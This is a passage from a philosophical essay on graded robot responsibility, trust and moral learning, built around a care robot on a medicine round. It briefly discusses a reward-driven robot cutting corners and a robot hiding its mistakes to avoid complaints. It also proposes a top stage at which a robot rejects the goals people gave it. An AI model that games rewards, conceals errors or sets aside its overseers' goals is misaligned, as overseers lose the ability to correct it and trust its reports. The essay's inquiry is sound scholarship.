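Adding motives would be harder. The mature robot can represent that a tricker says one thing and believes another, but not why, so it would trust the swindler with the perfect repayment record until he told his first lie. Children can mistrust someone who hasn't yet lied. At about five, they start to mistrust people whose interests oppose their own, such as opponents in a competitive game, as *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* notes. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that even three-year-olds prefer information from a benevolent person to information from a malevolent one.

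Accuracy can also be a poor guide to who is safe to follow. Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, tested whether children aged three to six would leave with a stranger who gave them accurate or inaccurate information. A child might go only by accuracy when looking for stickers, but doing so when deciding whether to leave with a stranger could put her in danger, because a stranger can get the facts right without meaning well.

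The robot's network contains nothing about what people owe one another. Vinanzi and colleagues cite Hawley, who ties distrust to commitments. But the informants never promised to tell the truth, and the robot would have treated them the same way if they had, because it can't distinguish a broken promise from a wrong guess.

*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (Pesch and Koenig, 2018) suggests that three- and four-year-olds distinguish between trusting someone to keep a promise and trusting the information she gives. An experimenter told each of 75 children either that she wanted them to have the best art supplies or that she was keeping the best for herself. Some of the children she had promised supplies got them, and others got only an apology. She then offered every child one marshmallow now, or two if they waited until she came back. Of the children who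 had got what she promised, 72 per cent waited the full fifteen minutes, compared with 40 per cent of those she had let down and 28 per cent of those she had told she was keeping the best. Children in the last two groups also shared less with her, but they were no less willing to ask her where something was hidden or to believe her answer.

Pesch and Koenig conclude that trusting a person to keep her word differs from trusting her as a source of information. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The children in all three groups did no better than chance when they chose between the experimenter and a stranger as sources, so the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. The experimenter who kept the best supplies also did roughly what she had said she would, and the children may have been responding to her selfishness. Still, the distinction is plausible for adults.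 A patient whose nurse has broken a promise to visit her may still believe what the nurse says about her medicine. The robot could keep separate scores for promises and for information, but a low score for promises would only make the robot expect less of the nurse, not think that she had let anybody down.

### Is this part of judgement?

On one reading of Loh's account, a responsible agent must be able to tell good sources from bad. Vinanzi's robot does this in a very small domain. It uses evidence to assess a particular person, revises that assessment when her behaviour changes, and acts on it. We would say that a child who did the same was beginning to show some judgement about people. It seems unfair to deny the robot any credit just because it uses arithmetic.

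However, deciding whether to rely on somebody also requires considering what would happen if she were wrong. With odds of 16 to 1, there is still about one chance in seventeen that Ana is wrong. That risk is acceptable when finding a sticker, but not when giving a patient a second dose of heart medicine. When a patient says that she has had her tablets, a sensible nurse considers how dangerous a missed or double dose would be, whether the patient might be confused, and whether there is a way to check. The nurse may believe the patient and still check the chart. Engineers can program a robot to take the consequences of errors into account, but somebody has to decide which consequences count and how much. In the sticker game, the engineers had decided this in advance.

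A nurse can also see that she wrongs a truthful patient by treating them as a liar, even if the patient gets the correct dose. To take that into account, the robot would have to recognise that people can have a claim to a fair hearing, which it could not learn from any record of their past answers.

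## Building responsibility up by stages

Vinanzi and colleagues built a sticker-finding robot that, in one very simple game, judged its informants about as well as a five-year-old does. If responsibility comes in degrees, as Loh thinks, a robot with a little judgement could be a little responsible, and engineers could make it more responsible by improving its capacities one at a time. This argument depends, however, on what exactly comes in degrees.

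### Graded capacities and a pass mark

The capacities that responsibility requires might come in degrees, with a minimum level below which an agent is not responsible at all. Agents above that minimum might then deserve different amounts of blame.

Loh moves directly from graded capacities to graded responsibility, and *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* cites Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets in support. An agent either belongs to an ordinary set or doesn't, but it can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose we could measure an agent's capacity $c$ on that scale, and let $r(c)$ be the degree to which it is responsible. Loh's view is then roughly that $r(c) = c$. With a minimum $m$, it might instead be

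$$r(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c < m \\[4pt] \dfrac{c-m}{1-m} & \text{if } c \ge m \end{cases}$$

If $m$ is 0.4, an agent with a capacity of 0.7 is responsible to degree 0.5. A robot with a capacity of 0.3 isn't responsible at all, although on Loh's view it would be responsible to degree 0.3. Both functions describe fuzzy sets, so we can't use Zadeh's theory to decide which is right.

If responsibility means answerability, there is good reason to expect it to require some minimum level of understanding. Someone with a limited grasp of the question "why didn't you come?" may give a poor answer, but something that can't understand the question at all can't answer it. The minimum may be vague, since a child doesn't become a responsible agent on any particular day. It may also depend on the task. A child can be responsible for hitting her brother well before she can be responsible for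 looking after money.

A single number is also misleading because Loh requires several capacities. A robot that talks brilliantly but has no autonomy might have a respectable average yet lack something Loh thinks responsibility needs. Each capacity should therefore have a minimum, so that extra eloquence doesn't make up for a missing capacity.

In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) observe that theories of responsibility have concentrated on the minimum conditions for being responsible, even though people ordinarily hold one another responsible to different degrees. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, in which a responsible agent must be able to recognise reasons and act on them, and argue that the better an agent can do both, the more responsible it is. A nurse at the end of a double shift may need a much louder complaint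 than usual before she notices that something is wrong, which makes her less responsible for missing it. A selfish nurse may also ignore complaints, but she has no such excuse, because she could respond to them if she chose.

How much blame an action deserves is a separate question from how responsible the agent is. A fully responsible nurse deserves little blame for being five minutes late and a great deal for stealing. Mild blame is therefore no evidence that an agent has little responsibility, and engineers can't show that a robot is slightly responsible by pointing out that people blame it slightly.

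### Children and adolescents

Children, for example, become responsible by stages. Suppose three visitors to the nursing home each cause a patient to miss her tablets. A three-year-old hides them as a game, a nine-year-old hides them to annoy his grandmother, and a fifteen-year-old volunteer promises to fetch them and then plays with her phone. The three-year-old isn't to blame, the nine-year-old is somewhat to blame, and the volunteer is more to blame, though probably less than a nurse would be. The law also distinguishes by age, but more crudely. Courts can't convict a child under ten in England and Wales, or under fourteen in Germany, and above that age they usually treat young offenders more leniently than adults.

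This supports a minimum with degrees above it rather than Loh's simple proportion. It also shows that adults can treat someone as more responsible than she is in order to help her develop. But the comparison with robots fails in several other ways.

Adults know roughly where a child's development leads because they have been through it, but nobody knows whether a care robot that can explain a delay is becoming answerable or has only become good at explaining delays. Children's capacities also tend to arrive in a familiar order, and a child who can discuss the ethics of promising can nearly always tell when somebody is waiting for her. A robot might be able to discuss promising without noticing that a patient is waiting. Adolescents often know what they should do but have trouble controlling themselves. A robot may have the opposite problem, since it never gets bored on a round but may not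 understand what the round is for.

A child is also one continuing individual. If the volunteer makes a mistake and learns from it, the same person has done both. But technicians can restore a robot to last month's state or install its software in forty other machines, and then it is unclear which individual has matured.

### Loh on Kismet, Cog and self-driving cars

In 2019 Loh applied these ideas to three kinds of machine, including Kismet, an expressive robot head, and Cog, a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks and his colleagues built at MIT. Loh classified them using Wallach and Allen's distinction between operational morality and functional morality, which is more independent.

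| Machine | What Loh noted about it | Loh's verdict | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kismet | It babbled, reacted to very simple questions and moved its ears, eyes, lips and head, but did not learn | Operational | An infant or an animal |
| Cog | It communicated and judged better than Kismet, and learned from experience | Weakly functional, or a very strong operational case | A very young child |
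| Self-driving cars | They communicated and judged at least as well as Cog, but did not learn | Operational | An infant or an animal |

Cog did better than the cars because it learned how to push a toy car. After many attempts to make the toy roll, it pushed only from the front or the back, because pushing from the side didn't work. Nobody had programmed it to solve the task that way. Cog did learn, but what it learned has nothing to do with morality, and it seems odd that this should bring it closer to responsibility than a vehicle that stops for pedestrians.

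Loh concludes that nobody can yet ascribe responsibility to artificial systems. If responsibility were strictly proportional to ability, the robot Cog should have had a small share. Loh's conclusion makes more sense if responsibility requires a minimum level of ability, which Cog, like a very young child, did not reach.

### Does unpredictable output show agency?

Loh also proposes a computational way to tell these machines apart. A *determined* algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. A *deterministic* algorithm also goes through the same sequence of states each time. Every deterministic algorithm is therefore determined, but not the other way round. For example, a program that sorts patients by room number might choose at random which two names to compare first. It would always produce the same list from the same patients, but its steps could vary, so it would be determined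 but not deterministic.

Loh suggests that machines running mostly on deterministic algorithms are closer to hammers than to moral agents. Those running mostly on determined but non-deterministic algorithms are operational, and those running mostly on non-determined algorithms are functional.

Suppose engineers train a neural network on thousands of simulated medicine rounds until it can handle broken lifts, sleeping patients and wet floors. They then freeze its settings and install it in the care robot. Given the same input, the robot does the same thing every time, in the same way, so by Loh's criterion it ranks with the hammer. If a technician adds a component that occasionally turns the robot left or right at random, its output varies and it moves up the scale, even though the change only makes it worse at its job.

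Language models make the difficulty more obvious. Many have a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At zero, a model should in principle always give the same reply to the same question, while at higher settings its replies vary. Its knowledge and grasp of reasons are the same in both cases. The distinction matters to Loh, who suggests that functional machines would have intrinsic value and operational ones only instrumental value. But raising this setting can't be enough to give a machine intrinsic value.

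Learning doesn't require non-determined algorithms, but Loh assumes it does, which is probably why the mark seemed attractive. The standard method for fitting a straight line to data learns from the data, and it always produces the same line from the same data. Whether a learning robot counts as determined can also depend on what we include in its input. If it greets a patient differently on Tuesday because of what she told it on Monday, it gives different outputs to the same "good morning", but it would give the same output to the same "good morning" with the same memories.

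It would be better to ask what makes the output vary. If a robot changes its route because a patient has explained that she is frightened of being alone, it has responded to a reason, even if its program is deterministic. Coates and Swenson's account does not require randomness either, since on their view responsibility depends on how well the agent recognises and acts on reasons.

### What has changed since 2019

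Loh's claim that self-driving cars lacked learning was doubtful even then, because developers had for years been training neural networks to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. Loh may have meant that the cars did not learn on the road, since most of their learning happens before they reach it. Loh also made a more important claim, that machines could learn only outside moral contexts or in weakly moral ones. Language models have made that claim out of date, and some robots now use them to interpret instructions and plan what to do.

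*Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports an experiment with standard ethical vignettes in which language models generally did better than non-expert humans on several dimensions of moral reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares lists, made by humans and by models, of the considerations that a good analysis of a moral case should mention. The leading models' lists included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human lists. A system that can do this has learned something about morality, whatever else it lacks.

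However, *Discerning What Matters* also argues that such vignettes make the task too easy, because they point out the morally relevant features in advance. A care robot has to work out for itself, from everything happening on the ward, that the lift is broken, the patient has sent the nurse away and the medicine is urgent.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues are more sceptical. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), they gave 13 language models six moral dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. Other language models then sorted the responses, more than 600 in all, into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the top about abstract principles. About half of adults reason mainly at stage 4, and about a fifth at stages 5 and 6. The models gave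 stage 5 or 6 justifications 86 per cent of the time, and even the smallest did so in most cases.

If this is right, the models started near the top of the stages rather than climbing them. Kasat and colleagues call this *moral ventriloquism*: the models have picked up the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it. But a machine that learns from adults' writing would naturally sound like an adult, and it isn't obvious that it must first reason like a child to reason well. Kasat and colleagues also emphasize that each model stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas. But someone could reason from principles about both a runaway trolley and a broken promise and still pay close attention to the differences between them.

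Some of the models justified their choices in the language of the top stages but chose actions that Kasat and colleagues associate with stages 3 and 4. A gap between reasons and actions would be serious, because an agent that doesn't act on the reasons it gives can't really answer for what it does. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions, so the same action can fit different stages. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz might steal a drug for his dying wife out of respect for her life or from fear of what her family would say. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

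*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the general problem as telling moral *performance* from moral *competence*. A model performs well if its outputs are morally acceptable, but it is competent only if it produces them for the right reasons. Haas and colleagues, whose work the paper draws on, worry that a model might imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they also point out that one model can argue from several incompatible moral perspectives. A barrister can do this too, but normally also has views of her own.

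Loh was right that nobody should ascribe responsibility to machines just because they can learn, but the reason has changed. In 2019, machines seemed unable to learn about morality. They have since learned a lot about it from human writing, but it is unclear how far that guides what they do. A robot could also contain a language model that gives excellent advice and a separate controller that does not use it.

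### Learning with a body

In developmental robotics, a machine acquires its abilities by interacting with its surroundings. Brooks argued in the 1990s that this was the only way a system could develop them, and his work established *behaviour-based robotics*. He built robots from simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, that connect sensing fairly directly to movement, instead of giving them a complete internal model of the world to plan with. Engineers later used the idea of child-like development in many robots, including Myon, Roboy and iCub, a humanoid about the size of a small child.

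A robot like iCub can start by moving its arm more or less at random and watching where its hand goes. It learns which movements take its hand where, and can then reach for a ball. Once it can reach, it can find out what rolls, what falls over and what a person calls each thing. Each ability gives it the experience it needs to learn the next one.

Loh reports that these roboticists think morality requires the same kind of experience. A nurse learns that "I'm fine" can mean several things by hearing many patients say it and seeing what happens next. Perhaps a robot would have to learn this the same way. It is less clear that it would need a body, since a camera, a microphone and a lot of time on the ward might be enough.

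Robots also get less reliable feedback from people than from toy cars. If Cog pushed the car from the side, the car stayed where it was, which gave Cog evidence of its mistake. Nothing comparable happens when a robot wrongs somebody. A patient may say nothing after being treated as a liar, or complain after being treated fairly. To learn what is wrong, a robot needs people to tell it, and they may be mistaken.

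### Kuipers on learning social norms

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers explains in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018) why robots should learn from people in this way. He argues that societies depend on cooperation, which depends on trust. Trusting others makes people vulnerable, so societies have norms that discourage exploiting that vulnerability.

Kuipers illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. If two prisoners both refuse to testify against each other, each spends one year in jail, and if both testify, each spends three. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other gets four years. Each prisoner does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but when both testify they end up worse off than if they had trusted each other. Kuipers fears that robots designed to maximise a simple reward of their own would behave like these prisoners. A care robot rewarded for the number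 of deliveries it makes might leave a slow patient's tablets outside her door.

He doesn't think engineers can simply write the norms down. Some decisions leave no time to deliberate, situations vary endlessly, and every short rule has exceptions. Children begin with a few rules and stories from adults and gradually learn finer distinctions, and Kuipers proposes that robots do the same by collecting *cases*. A case has the form

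$$\langle S, A, S', v \rangle$$

where $S$ is a situation, $A$ is what somebody did in it, $S'$ is the result, and $v$ is a moral evaluation. For the missed tablets, $S$ includes the broken lift, the waiting patient and the absent nurse, $A$ is waiting by the lift, $S'$ is a missed dose, and $v$ is *bad*.

The robot would use its cases at different speeds:

1. When something happens, it quickly finds the most similar cases and adapts the actions that turned out well.
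2. Afterwards it evaluates the result and stores a new case. People may ask it to explain itself and tell it where it went wrong.
3. Over a much longer time, it combines many similar cases into a rule, for example that anyone who can't keep an appointment should let the other person know.

Kuipers thinks near misses are especially useful. If the lift sticks for a few minutes but the tablets arrive just in time, the robot might work out that it should check the lift before telling a patient when to expect the tablets.

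This is a sensible way to build a better care robot, but a lot depends on where the evaluations come from. Küçükuncular (2026) points out in *Robots and AI are not one moral category* that norms are not automatically ethical, and that a robot that enacts them can reinforce bias and paternalism. If staff in a nursing home habitually ignore complaints from confused patients, the robot may learn that ignoring such complaints is good. Children pick up bad norms too, but some later notice that a norm is cruel and reject it. A robot could do that only if some of its cases, or something else it cared about, counted against the norm.

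Kuipers doesn't claim that this would make robots responsible. He says robots can follow social norms without being true moral agents, and leaves open whether they could ever take responsibility in the sense of caring about the consequences of failing to meet it. He describes earning trust as showing consistently good behaviour, which is closer to earning reliance.

He also notes that engineers might copy one robot's moral expertise into another, as long as the two were similar enough. This is awkward for Loh, who says that the capacities for responsibility have to be learned rather than simply given. A new robot with a copy of an experienced robot's cases would have the same abilities on its first day at work. If those abilities are what matters, the new robot is as capable of answering for its future actions as the experienced one. It wouldn't be responsible for the missed tablets, though,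 because it wasn't there.

### Trust and blame as training

People also help others become responsible by trusting them early. In Holton's example, a shopkeeper learns that his new employee was convicted of petty theft, but decides to trust him with the till anyway. The shopkeeper may hope that trusting the man will help make him trustworthy, even if he doesn't believe he is yet. H. J. N. Horsburgh called this *therapeutic trust* in 1960, and Victoria McGeer has since argued that such hopeful trust can empower people by showing them what they could become.

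A shopkeeper's trust can make an employee more responsible only if the employee realises that the shopkeeper had a choice, and cares what he himself or the shopkeeper thinks of him. A care robot could perhaps register that a patient was counting on it, and learn to give this more weight after seeing what happened when it failed her. But practice and correction would be enough to explain that improvement. Engineers could test whether trust contributed by giving two copies of a robot the same practice and telling only one of them that the staff had chosen to depend on it. If both developed in the same way, trust made no difference to their development.

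Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, suggests another way trust in machines can do good. Someone who says that she *trusts* a machine, rather than just relies on it, tells others that she expects it to meet moral standards, and its designers may respond by improving it. Distrust can have the same effect. This is plausible, but the trust then influences the designers, not the robot. Viehoff adds that whether such trust is appropriate depends on how risky it is and how likely the machine is to fall short. A nursing home could reasonably trust a robot with newspapers before trusting it with medication. It shouldn't try to encourage the robot by sending the night nurse home, because the patients would bear the risk.

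Blame can also train people, as it does Gogoshin's sports fan who skips his friend's move. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü take a similar view of machines in *Robots*. They treat responsibility as a way to regulate a whole system of people and machines, so it makes sense to ascribe a degree of responsibility to a robot if doing so helps the system work safely. They also suggest that engineers could make praise and blame meaningful to a robot, as goals and obstacles already are.

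But engineers can also regulate a robot by lowering a score, and that isn't blame, because blaming someone means telling them what they did wrong. Suppose a nurse tells the robot, "She sent me away because you said you were coming, and then you left her waiting." If the robot afterwards only waits by broken lifts less often, the reproach had the same effect as a low score would have. If it also starts to warn patients' families when it can't ring them back as agreed, it has learned from what the nurse said.

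How the robot responds to unfair blame matters just as much. A nine-year-old will protest if his parents blame him for something his sister did. A robot that changes its behaviour after every complaint, fair or not, is learning to avoid complaints, which it could also do by hiding its mistakes.

Therapeutic trust offers a way out of the circle between trust and responsibility. The shopkeeper need only assume that his employee can respond to being trusted, not that he is already trustworthy. Each time the employee responds, he becomes slightly more trustworthy and slightly more fit to be held responsible for the till. A robot could develop in the same way, but only if it could already treat somebody's reliance on it as a reason for acting.

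### A ladder for the care robot

The stages below combine Loh's graded capacities, Jones's account of trustworthiness, the research on machine promises, and Hakli and Mäkelä's demand for authentic values. Nobody else has proposed exactly this sequence. Each stage applies to one kind of task, here the medicine round.

| Stage | Capacity | Test | What people could then say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing | Brings the tablets on time under stated conditions | Measure failures separately for working lifts, broken lifts and patients who refuse | It is reliable, and people may rely on it |
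| Noticing reliance | Treats a patient's counting on it as a reason | Vary whether she has a backup, in situations nobody planned for | It is trustworthy on the round, in a limited sense |
| Keeping commitments | Says only what it can do, and does it because it said so | Offer it a more rewarding errand, and have the wrong person cancel the promise | It can undertake things, at least in a limited way |
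| Exchanging reasons | Explains and justifies its conduct, accepts fair criticism and rejects unfair criticism | See whether a criticism changes what it does in quite different cases | It is answerable for the round, with a small share of responsibility |
| Revising its ends | Can question and reject the goals people gave it | Place copies in different homes and see whether they come to value different things for good reasons | Its responsibility is its own, alongside that of the people around it |

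The robot that waited by the lift was somewhere on the *performing* stage, and it failed at that stage whenever the lift failed. On this scheme it would have no share of the responsibility, and neither would a robot that kept its commitments but couldn't discuss them. To be answerable, a robot must at least be able to exchange reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä would set a higher minimum, because they would say that a robot that can't reject its goals only recites somebody else's reasons.

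A robot needn't develop these abilities in order. One with a language model might justify its actions fluently but bring the tablets late every other night. Fluency alone shouldn't place it in a high stage, so a robot should count as having reached a stage only if it has also passed the ones below. It might also lose a stage after an update, so the staff would have to test it again.

Resentment and punishment do not become appropriate at any of these stages. Whether they could ever be appropriate responses to a robot depends on whether accountability requires feelings, which none of these tests would settle.

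### Does good performance ever add up to an answer?

Critics can rightly object that at the *performing* stage, a robot gets no closer to being answerable however reliable it becomes. A robot that has brought the tablets on time ten thousand times is no better able to explain the one time it didn't. But the higher stages require a robot to respond to somebody's reliance, to a promise or to an argument, and an agent uses these abilities when it answers for something.

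A critic may object that all the tests measure behaviour, so a good enough imitation could pass them. We also judge people by their behaviour, but we know that other people are built much as we are, and hardly anyone learns to discuss morality just by predicting what others would say. A language model learns largely that way, so its moral talk is weaker evidence than a person's. Testers therefore have to change the reasons for acting and check whether the robot's *actions* change with them. Engineers can also look inside the machine to find out what produced an action, which parents can't do with their children.

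Gudmunsen raises a related worry about *moral deference*. An artificial system may respond correctly to moral reasons only because it relies on what people have told it about them, and he argues that such a system isn't responsible for its answers. Small children also take most of their morality from their parents, and they aren't fully responsible either. As they grow up, they start to ask why, and sometimes they reject the answer. This is a good reason to include the stage of revising ends.

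### Would it be wrong to build a responsible robot?

Even if engineers could build a robot that reached the highest stage of responsibility, perhaps they shouldn't. *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai, 2023) argues this about weapons. If an autonomous weapon lacks human-like capacities, nobody can hold it responsible, so it shouldn't decide whom to kill. If it has them, making it solely to kill and be killed would be unacceptably cruel, like creating human beings for that purpose.

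Zárdai is writing only about war, which is much more terrible than a medicine round, but the word "solely" applies to nursing homes as well. It would be strange to buy a robot for a single purpose if it could question its ends, and stranger still to reset it when it reached the wrong answer. If a couple had a child solely to work in the family's nursing home, they would wrong her by giving her no chance of another life, not by having her. The objection is therefore mainly to how people would treat a responsible robot. It remains serious because few companies would pay to develop a product that might decide to leave its job.

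The charge of cruelty also depends on the robot being able to suffer, or at least have experiences. Zárdai assumes that anything with all the other capacities for responsibility would also be conscious. If Semler is right that a moral agent need not be conscious, a responsible robot might be unable to suffer, in which case resetting it wouldn't be cruel. It might still be disrespectful to argue with an agent, hear its reasons and then erase them.

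The patients' interests matter too, because a robot that learns by making mistakes will make some that affect the people in its care. People who are ill and can't leave are the wrong people for it to practise on. Parents also let their children learn from mistakes, but in situations where a mistake won't leave a stranger without her medicine.

Gudmunsen gives a more interesting reason for going ahead, which is that artificial moral agents with values of their own could look at morality from a non-human point of view and might notice errors and biases that humans share. That may be worth pursuing in research, with safeguards for whatever the researchers create, but it does not justify putting such an agent on a medicine round. Patients need a robot that notices when they are counting on it and claims to do only what it can, which is well short of the top of the ladder. They also need a person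 who will answer for the robot when it fails.
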